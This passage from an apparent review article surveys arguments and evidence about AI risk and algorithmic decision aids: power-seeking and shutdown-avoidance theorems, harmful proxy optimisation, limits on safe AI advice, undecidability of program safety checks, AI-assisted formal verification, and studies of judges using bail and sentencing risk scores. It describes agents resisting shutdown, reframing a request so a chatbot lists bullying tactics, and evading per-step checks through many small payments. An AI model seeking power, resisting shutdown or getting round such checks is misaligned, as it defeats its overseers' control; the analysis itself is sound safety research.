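The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce every goal compatible with it. In CoinRun, for example, a goal that rewards reaching coins in the training levels and walls everywhere else fits the training. Under this assumption, that goal is as likely as the goal of reaching coins everywhere. Real training probably favours some compatible goals over others, perhaps the simpler ones. Only experiments on trained systems can show whether the favoured goals lead agents to avoid shutdown.

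### When power predicts a choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to sceptics' arguments, including those in an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He uses decision trees instead of Markov decision processes, so an agent can rank final outcomes in any way and need not add up rewards over time. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he treats every assignment of utilities to outcomes as equally likely as any permutation of it, and rules none out. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of arguments that every highly optimised agent must do so.

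Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concludes that the claim may have little predictive value. Ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. For example, a robot that can take either a van or the key to a workshop gains different abilities from each, and the better choice depends on its goal.

The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most prefers, so no other option would serve it better. No AI system has yet been in that position, which makes the theory hard to test.

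Tarsney does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because he is unsure how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of an agent. The argument also requires that developers cannot be very confident before release that they have removed these tendencies. Thorstad's example of the old lady shows why a tendency shared by most possible goals need not appear in a well-trained agent. Developers still have reason to test for such a tendency, because they cannot assume that the training went well.

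### Maximising an incomplete goal

The power-seeking theorems don't explain where a harmful goal might come from. People might create one by giving an agent an incomplete version of what they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every feature, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce one feature to increase another.

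Suppose a robot divides ten units of a resource between two goods, a and b. Their true value to its owner is √a + √b, but the robot's proxy is √a. It starts with one unit in a and gradually moves the rest over from b:

| a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

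The proxy and the true value rise together until the split is equal. After that, every gain on the proxy lowers the true value, which falls from 4.47 to 3.16. An owner who checked only during the first half of the process would see nothing wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and improve its score.

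This is not always harmful. If the true value were a + b, moving units from one good to the other would change nothing. The table shows a loss, but it is limited because b cannot fall below zero. Another of their theorems gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and a missing feature must be able to fall far enough.

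For example, suppose the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), a and b always total ten units, and b can go below zero to represent damage. An equal split has a value of about −0.01. The robot will finish at a value of −148 if b can fall to −5, and at about −22,000 if b can fall to −10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1. If the other two then fall to zero, the total is 14.1. The designers leave well-being out because it is extremely hard to measure.

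The model assumes that cutting back on a feature the proxy omits always frees resources for the others, which is often untrue. A delivery company that stops maintaining its vans saves money this month but delivers fewer parcels next year, so a far-sighted robot that counted only parcels would still maintain the vans. The model also assumes that the robot optimises the proxy as far as possible, but a weaker robot might stop while optimising it was still beneficial.

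Another assumption is that the robot takes its proxy literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests an AI can understand much more than the words of an instruction. It is weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act after long training on a flawed measure of success.

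Neth (2026) uses the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization* to examine when maximising a proxy does harm. Neth accepts that proxies can be useful when true values are too complicated to guide a decision, but suggests that the conditions for harm pose a problem for applying decision theory. The problem also affects people. Someone who lists the costs and benefits of several houses and buys the one with the highest total is maximising a proxy if the list is incomplete.

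Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any feature that its proxy leaves out. If the proxy values the remaining features correctly, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But in the table all ten units are in use, so holding b at 9 would leave none to add to a. Features that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

The other remedy is for the owner to revise the proxy regularly. In the table, she would begin with a, because an extra unit of it is worth more to her than an extra unit of b, and stop the robot when the split was equal. With more features, she could combine the remedies by having the robot trade, at each step, only between the feature she values most at the margin and the one she values least, leaving the rest unchanged. In the model, this eventually leads to the best possible state.

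Revising the proxy works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react. If it might destroy a lot of b for a tiny gain in a, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by turning it off immediately. She must also remain able to turn it off or change its proxy, and the power-seeking theorems give some reason to doubt that a capable agent would let her.

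## Proofs of what AI assistants and safety checks cannot guarantee

An AI that always let its owner switch it off could still do harm by helping the wrong person. Mattsson and colleagues asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they expected a coworker to try this on them and asked which strategies to watch for, it gave them a list with examples. A bully could send the second request too. They also asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. Claude replied that no such answer was possible, but that advice written for the target, such as keeping notes and talking to a manager, would come close. Such advice may still omit something the target needs or tell the bully something useful. The researchers built a model to find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid both problems.

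### Advice that both sides can read

In the model, a defender and an attacker each choose one action at the same time, and whatever one gains the other loses. An AI advises both but cannot tell them apart, so its advice is public.

For example, a guard can watch either a warehouse or an office, and a thief can break into one of them. A break-in costs the guard's employer 3 at an unwatched warehouse, 1 at an unwatched office, and nothing at a watched building. If the guard always watched the warehouse, the thief would go to the office, so she should choose at random. Watching the warehouse three quarters of the time gives an average loss of 0.75 wherever the thief goes, and no other plan guarantees a smaller average. The thief's best plan is to go to the warehouse a quarter of the time, which causes an average loss of 0.75 whatever the guard does.

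With thousands of buildings, these plans are much harder to find. Mattsson and colleagues assume that both players can solve systems of linear equations but may be unable to find their best strategies without help. The AI has no such limit. Their Theorem 2 states that if the attacker can calculate everything the defender can, three requirements cannot all hold:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
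- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
- No situational awareness: both players can read the same advice and have everything they need to interpret it.

The proof shows how the attacker can use the advice to find his own best strategy. He first works out the defender's best strategy, just as she does, and then finds which of his actions would hurt her most against it. In almost all games, there are exactly as many of these as actions in her mix. His best strategy combines them so that all the actions in her mix do equally well, which gives him linear equations with a single solution.

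In the example, the thief sees that the employer would lose 0.75 on average whichever building he robs. If he goes to the warehouse with probability q, the average loss is 1 − q when the guard watches the warehouse and 3q when she watches the office. These are equal when q is 1/4. In a large game, the hard part is finding out which of many actions belong in the mix, and the defender's strategy reveals them.

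The result matters only if finding a best strategy is harder than solving linear equations, as most computer scientists believe. Otherwise the attacker would not need the advice.

"Harm" here also means only that the attacker can find his best strategy, whether or not anyone loses more as a result. If the guard and the thief had both been choosing by coin toss, the average loss would have been 1, and publishing the advice would have reduced it to 0.75. The advice would hurt the guard only if she had been losing less than 0.75 because the thief was choosing badly.

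Like the fairness theorem, this one is useful because it identifies which requirements a developer could give up. The AI can meet any two of them, depending on whether it advises only the defender, advises everyone or says nothing. But the theorem does not measure how much helpfulness a developer must give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

### When information helps and when it hurts

In a second model, the players lack facts instead of computing power. A treasure is in one of two places with equal probability, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

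If neither the defender nor the attacker knows where the treasure is, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender, she always searches the right place and the attacker searches there too half the time, so she gets 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1, or 3/4. If the AI tells both, they split the treasure and she is back to 1/2, so the advice helps her only if it is private.

An AI can sometimes help a defender more by publishing only some of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice matters, and in the other two only the attacker's does. The defender averages 1/2 if the AI publishes everything, but 3/4 if it reveals the situation only when her choice matters. Software companies try something similar when they tell customers to install an update without describing the flaw it fixes, although attackers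 can often find the flaw by studying the update.

When the players' interests are not completely opposed, an AI that is competent and tries only to help the defender can leave her worse off. In the next game, she may guess which of two equally likely situations she is in, or decline to guess. The attacker chooses L or R at the same time. Each cell gives her payoff and then his:

| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
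|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, a guess is wrong half the time, so she declines to guess. The attacker expects this and chooses R, and she gets 3. If an AI privately tells her which situation she is in, she always guesses correctly. The attacker knows about the AI and switches to L, and she gets 2. The attacker gets 1 in both cases, so he gains nothing from her loss.

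Once the attacker has chosen L, the AI cannot fix this by withholding its advice, because at that point the advice raises her payoff from 1 to 2. She would have to convince him before he chooses that she would receive no advice.

Public advice can backfire too. In another of their games, an AI can reveal whether a defender is strong or weak. It reveals strength because that deters attackers, but attackers then conclude that any defender it says nothing about is weak. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. A company that certifies well-protected networks could expose its other customers in the same way.

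### What a real product could change

The model allows only one exchange, but a chatbot can ask questions before it decides whether to help. Someone with a cruel coworker can describe what happened and how it felt, but an attacker can invent a story or behave well for weeks before asking for what he wants. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the value of a longer conversation depends on what the AI can verify and how much effort the pretence takes. A bored bully may give up after two questions, while a gang planning a bank robbery will probably keep answering.

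Identity checks remove the third requirement. Developers already give only approved organisations early access to some of their most capable models. An AI could also encrypt its advice so that only a verified defender could read it. The theorem would then no longer apply, but someone would have to decide whom to approve, and honest users would have to give up some privacy. An approved user could also pass the advice on.

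Unlike the AI in the model, a real AI makes mistakes, so it may help the defender less, or the attacker more, than its developer intended. A developer could deliberately make advice less precise, but honest customers would also get worse answers and might switch to a competitor. The attacker could switch too, and a refusal protects nobody if a rival product answers the same question. The model leaves out this possibility because it has only one AI.

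The theorem also assumes that the attacker can calculate whatever the defender can. A bank with a data centre may be able to use advice that a thief with a laptop cannot. Mattsson and colleagues suggest studying cases where the two sides have unequal computing power, to see whether limiting attackers' access to computing would help.

The assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss is harder to remove, because the definitions of help and harm depend on it. A burglar wants money, and both he and the homeowner are better off if nobody is home when he breaks in. Without the assumption, a developer would have to decide whose losses count. The game in which the payoff falls from 3 to 2 also shows that testing individual answers is not enough. Every answer the assistant gives helps the defender, and she is worse off only because the attacker changes his plans when he learns that she has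 an assistant. A developer could detect this only by studying how people behave after the product's release.

### Why no check can clear every program

Many AI assistants write programs as well as giving advice. A gatekeeper could read each program's code before it runs and decide whether the program is safe. No such check can work for every program, for a reason that Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s.

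The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker always answered correctly, someone could write a program that gives the checker its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be correct.

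Rice's theorem extends this to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They call a system aligned if its outputs always pass a test called a judge function, and conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

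*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that works on a puzzle and opens a safe only if it finds a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The puzzle might be to find an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but as of November 2026 nobody had proved it, so nobody could certify that the program would never open the safe. A safety check that recognised every safe program would have to recognise every unsolvable puzzle, which would solve the halting problem.

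Watching a program can prove that it is unsafe if it breaks a rule, but a thousand steps without a violation do not prove that it is safe. Some rules are even harder to check, such as a rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it reads. If the report stops growing with one memo but continues with the other, an observer cannot tell whether the first run has finished or is just slow. No procedure can confirm every leak, and none can confirm the absence of leaks in every leak-free program.

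Real computers have limited memory and time, so in principle a gatekeeper could check everything they might do. For example, it can check a rule about a program's first hour by running the program in isolation for an hour. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

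These results all concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This finding is reassuring if an assistant is merely careless, but less so if someone has designed its programs to get past the gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. For instance, a company could accept only programs written in a language with no command for deleting files. It would turn away many harmless programs, but most of their authors could rewrite them. However, adding rules can never make the list complete. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable set of rules omits some acceptable program of about the same length as the rules.

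### Building systems that permit a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" can be proved to stop. Engineers can keep larger programs open to such proofs by building them from parts whose behaviour they understand.

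Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems so that they always stop. Most neural networks already do when they produce a single output, because they perform a fixed number of operations. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs, but even 100 bits gives about 10^30 cases.

An easier method is to check each output as the system produces it and replace any that a judge function rejects with a default that the judge accepts. A bank's chatbot, for example, could replace every rejected answer with a request to phone the bank. Every answer that reached a customer would then pass the judge, however unpredictable the network was. But this guarantees only that answers pass the judge, and a judge that checked only for swear words would accept bad financial advice.

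Agents weaken the guarantee further. A language model stops writing when it reaches a length limit, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps and forcing the agent into a final state when it reaches that limit. The agent will then stop, but the judge may still miss harm that builds up over several steps, which it could catch only by examining the whole series. For example, if the judge approves any payment below $1,000, an agent can empty an account by making many small payments.

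Melo and colleagues also propose penalising the system for running past its deadline, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. This is weaker than a counter that the system cannot alter, because training with a penalty does not guarantee that an agent will try to avoid it. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if the agent is controlling a hospital pump. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed stopping makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

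### What 123 software proofs cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows that properties of particular programs can be proved on a large scale. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but they cover only the inputs tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into theorems about every possible input under 64 megabytes. The proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally on any such input, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, confirmed the proofs.

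According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could write data outside the memory reserved for it. These fixes would have made the software safer even if nobody trusted the proofs.

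The property is much narrower than correctness. An image library that turned every photograph black would satisfy it, as long as it exited normally. The proofs also assume a model of a computer that has a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, runs Linux, and performs one task at a time. OpenNET notes that they do not cover problems caused by running several tasks at once, loading other code while the program runs, or faulty hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading cells can change a value stored next to them, so the guarantee from a proof that assumes memory works as specified may not hold.

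A proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't automatically apply to most desktop computers and servers, because their x86 processors run different instructions. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover the complete run of an ordinary x86 program on Linux. He explains that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

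A fault can also lie just outside the verified part of a system. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified version of the compression program zlib. The testing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that Lean programs need to run.

### When the model or the specification is wrong

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, errors become more likely to lie in the statements being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, explain in *The proof is in the spec* that one way this happens is that the formal model may not match the software. Researchers asked Claude to model one program's method of keeping copies of data consistent, and it returned essentially the version in the original academic paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with the program. In a comparison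 of leading AI systems, the models they wrote scored nearly 100 per cent for following the rules of the formal language, but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

The specification may also fail to express what its author wanted. In one test, an AI tool had to translate the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

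Anthropic's method reduces both dangers because its specifications came from existing tests and its proofs concern the compiled program itself, not an AI's description of it. Where no exact specification exists, researchers have to test their own. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. The proof alone could not show how well that description matched CPython, so the researchers ran the interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two disagreed on 0.05 per cent of them, about 850, and all the differences were known edge cases.

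Harm in the physical world is much harder to specify than a crash. A crash happens inside the computer, which the model describes completely for this purpose. Whether an answer about chemicals helps a poisoner depends on who reads it, what else they know and what materials they have. Großmann gives the example of an AI that improves how a drug binds to a protein. This work may be harmless until a new disease appears that relies on a similar bond. The same answer could then help someone make a weapon. Because the output is identical in both cases, no test of the output alone could distinguish them.

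A company can still prove a limited physical claim, such as that a robot arm's controller never commands a speed above a set limit. It would then need measurements to show that the motor follows the controller's commands and that the limit is low enough to prevent injury, because neither the motor nor the injury is part of the program.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a version of Turing's argument to prove that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The result depends heavily on how they define these terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person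 has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system's task is to decide whether programs stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries the system about whether the program itself stops. If the answer is "stops", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer "stops", because that would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the system can never give that answer, so by definition it does not reason at human level.

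The same argument would imply that a person who never makes a false claim does not reason at human level either. If such a person, Alice, is asked "Will you answer no to this question?", both yes and no would be false, so she has to stay silent. A bystander who trusts her can correctly say that she will not answer no.

The person's advantage over the AI comes entirely from trusting that the system is accurate. The person has proved only that the program stops if the system is accurate, so if it is not, the conclusion may be false. An AI that could give conditional answers could state the same thing without contradicting itself, but the task allows only "stops", "does not stop" and "don't know".

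A system also fails the definition of human-level reasoning if it leaves a single problem unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions might allow all three qualities. But they prove a similar result for systems that only estimate the probability that a program will stop, even if the estimates may be off by 25 percentage points. Training a new system on the troublesome program does not help either, because someone can write another one about the new system.

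They extend the result to checks for harmful behaviour, the case that matters most to someone running a gatekeeper. They suggest that programs that call the AI checking them may become plausible as AI systems become more general. A gatekeeper that refuses every program it cannot clear will refuse these too, including some that are harmless, but the theorem does not imply that it must admit a harmful one.

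## How judges and other people use risk scores

Judges are usually free to ignore a risk score, whereas a gatekeeper program can refuse whatever it cannot clear. The fairness theorems describe scores and flags, not the decisions that send defendants home or to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a score is often only an input to a larger process in which a person decides. Evidence about how people use scores in their decisions comes from experiments with volunteers, from a court that received scores in a random half of its cases, and from the records of states that adopted a risk-scoring tool.

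### What volunteers did with a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used records of 47,141 Black and white felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. About 30 per cent of them then missed a court date or were arrested again. Green and Chen trained a risk tool on each defendant's age, type of offence, and record of earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The tool was well calibrated and about as accurate as the tools courts use.

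In June 2018, researchers recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about 25 defendants and estimated, to the nearest 10 per cent, the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. All participants saw the defendants' race and gender, and a randomly chosen group also saw the risk tool's estimate. Participants earned more for better estimates, under a scoring rule that gave 1 for a perfect estimate and 0.75 for an estimate of 50 per cent.

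| Who made the estimate | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw no score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped participants, but they would have done even better by copying it. Nobody in this experiment was very good at the task. If 30 per cent of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, as in the full data, a person who answered "30 per cent" every time would have earned about 0.79.

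Green and Chen compared how far the score moved people from their unaided estimate towards the tool's for Black and white defendants. An influence of 0.68 means that if people who do not see the score put the risk at 40 per cent on average and the tool's estimate is 50 per cent, people who see the score put it at 46.8 per cent on average. When the tool's estimate was lower than the unaided one, its influence was about 0.6 for both races, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

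That is a relative difference of 26 per cent, but the effect on the estimates was small. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This gap was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the answers about each defendant (p = 0.076). It was significant when they counted every answer separately (p = 0.003), but answers from the same person are not independent.

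Participants also went above the tool's estimate for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones. Race itself did not predict these higher estimates, but earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates did. The tool's estimate already included those factors, so participants were counting them twice. Black defendants had more of them on average. Even so, the score lowered the false positive rate for both races, closing about 39 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the tool for each.

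Unlike judges, the Mechanical Turk workers heard no lawyers, sent nobody to jail and faced no criticism for a mistake. Other experiments with lay people have found weaker reactions. *Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes one in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions at all. They often predicted a new arrest even when they thought its probability was well below 50 per cent, so a better estimate would not necessarily have changed their answer.

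Judges do more than predict risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many government decisions balance risk against other goals. More accurate predictions may therefore not lead to better decisions.

### A randomised trial in a working court

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment on real defendants. From a person's age and criminal history, the tool calculates one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new criminal activity. It also flags people with a raised risk of violence. A further set of rules turns these results into a recommendation. The main choice is between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which a person must pay before release.

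Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for the first year's cases give these rates:

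| | No score (943 cases) | Score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily explain differences of this size. But similar averages could also hide a real improvement, if the score made the judge stricter with risky people and more lenient with safe ones. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues looked for such an improvement in a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the score and in 75.5 per cent with it. The score therefore had some influence, but the researchers still had to find out whether it had led to better decisions.

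It is hard to establish whether giving judges a risk score reduces unnecessary cash bail, because nobody knows how the people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomising which cases come with a score can get round this. The cases with and without a score should then contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of these people receive one when the judge has the score, fewer of them must be receiving unnecessary cash bail.

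In the first year's data, 52.4 per cent of the group without scores received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity, compared with 53.1 per cent of the group with scores. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and then had new criminal activity also fell, from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Both changes are improvements, but they are too small to distinguish from chance. In a fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of the outcomes.

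The study also examined what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. In the cases where the judge did not see a score, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, and the judge imposed it on 25 per cent. Following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data favour neither the judge nor the tool.

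This is the opposite of the laboratory result, in which the tool did better than people. The judge in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, while Green and Chen's participants had little information beyond what their tool used. The judge's extra information is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the tools and tasks also differed.

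Imai and colleagues found signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men at high risk, with no substantial effect on racial differences. The tool does not use gender, so if the pattern is real, it came from how the judge applied the scores. The data included only 400 women, so the finding is tentative and should be tested in a larger sample.

### Why the trial changed so little

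The first year's data covered about 40 per cent of the trial. The final results appeared in Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). Over the whole trial, the scores clearly affected decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the court saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when it did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

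The county had hoped for improvements, but 28 per cent of people in the group with scores had new criminal activity, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness either.

They offer two explanations as best guesses. One is that the tool separated people poorly by risk in Dane County, where those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that the kind of bail people received made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people, such as those who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

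If that is right, even a perfect score could have done little to change behaviour. If a score changes 13 of every 100 decisions, as it did for people with a score of 5, and 5 per cent of the people affected respond to bail, fewer than one person in 100 will behave differently. This also limits the practical meaning of the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have stopped them.

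The trial is the best evidence on how a score affects decisions, because the two groups differed only by chance. But it covers only one tool in one county. The researchers are running similar trials elsewhere, which should show whether bail is as ineffective there.

### Recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the state required judges to consider the risk assessment in every pretrial decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson examined what changed after the law took effect.

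As Green and Chen summarise her findings, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 per cent of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35 per cent before falling back towards its old level. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges returned to their old habits.

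The overall release rate changed less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants at 63 per cent before the law and 67 per cent after it. If judges had followed the tool, the rate would have risen by 37 points instead of 4. One likely reason for the difference between 13 points and 4 is that some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities.

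Comparing only the years before and after a law can't separate its effects from those of other changes at the same time. The scores were already in use before June 2011, when the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a certain score. To better isolate the effect of that recommendation, the economist Albright compared the change for defendants below the cut-off with the change for those above it.

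Suppose the share of lower-risk defendants who avoid money bail rises from 30 to 48 per cent, while the share of higher-risk defendants who avoid it rises from 20 to 23 per cent. Whatever else happened that year presumably affected both groups equally, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 18 − 3, or 15 percentage points. This estimate is wrong if something other than the recommendation affected only one of the groups.

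Albright found that the recommendations increased lenient bail by 50 per cent. If judges had cared only about predicting misconduct, a recommendation based on a score they already had should have changed nothing. Albright argues that the recommendations made visible mistakes less damaging to judges, who could say afterwards that they had followed official advice. Two courts with identical scores could therefore make different decisions if only one attaches a recommendation.

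Judges also overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding on racial disparities. Suppose that before the reform, 40 per cent of white defendants and 30 per cent of Black defendants with a given score avoided money bail, and that afterwards the figures were 60 and 50 per cent. The gap is still 10 points, but judges override the recommendation for 40 per cent of the white defendants and 50 per cent of the Black ones. Unequal overrides therefore show that defendants with the same score receive different treatment, but not that the tool made the difference larger.

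### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk people convicted of felonies from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured its effects using the timing of its introduction and the cut-offs in its scores. People just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same risk, but judges receive different advice about them, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off is probably due to the advice.

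In an earlier version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. These changes largely offset each other, and in the published version they found no detectable reduction in imprisonment and no gain in public safety. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

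Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while judges gave Black defendants longer ones. Some of these departures may reflect goals that the tool ignores. For example, a judge can regard youth as a reason for mercy even though young people reoffend more often. Such goals do not justify longer sentences for Black defendants. As in Kentucky, though, the racial gap seen in the overrides could predate the tool.

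Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned people who looked dangerous in ways the tool does not record, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

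### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

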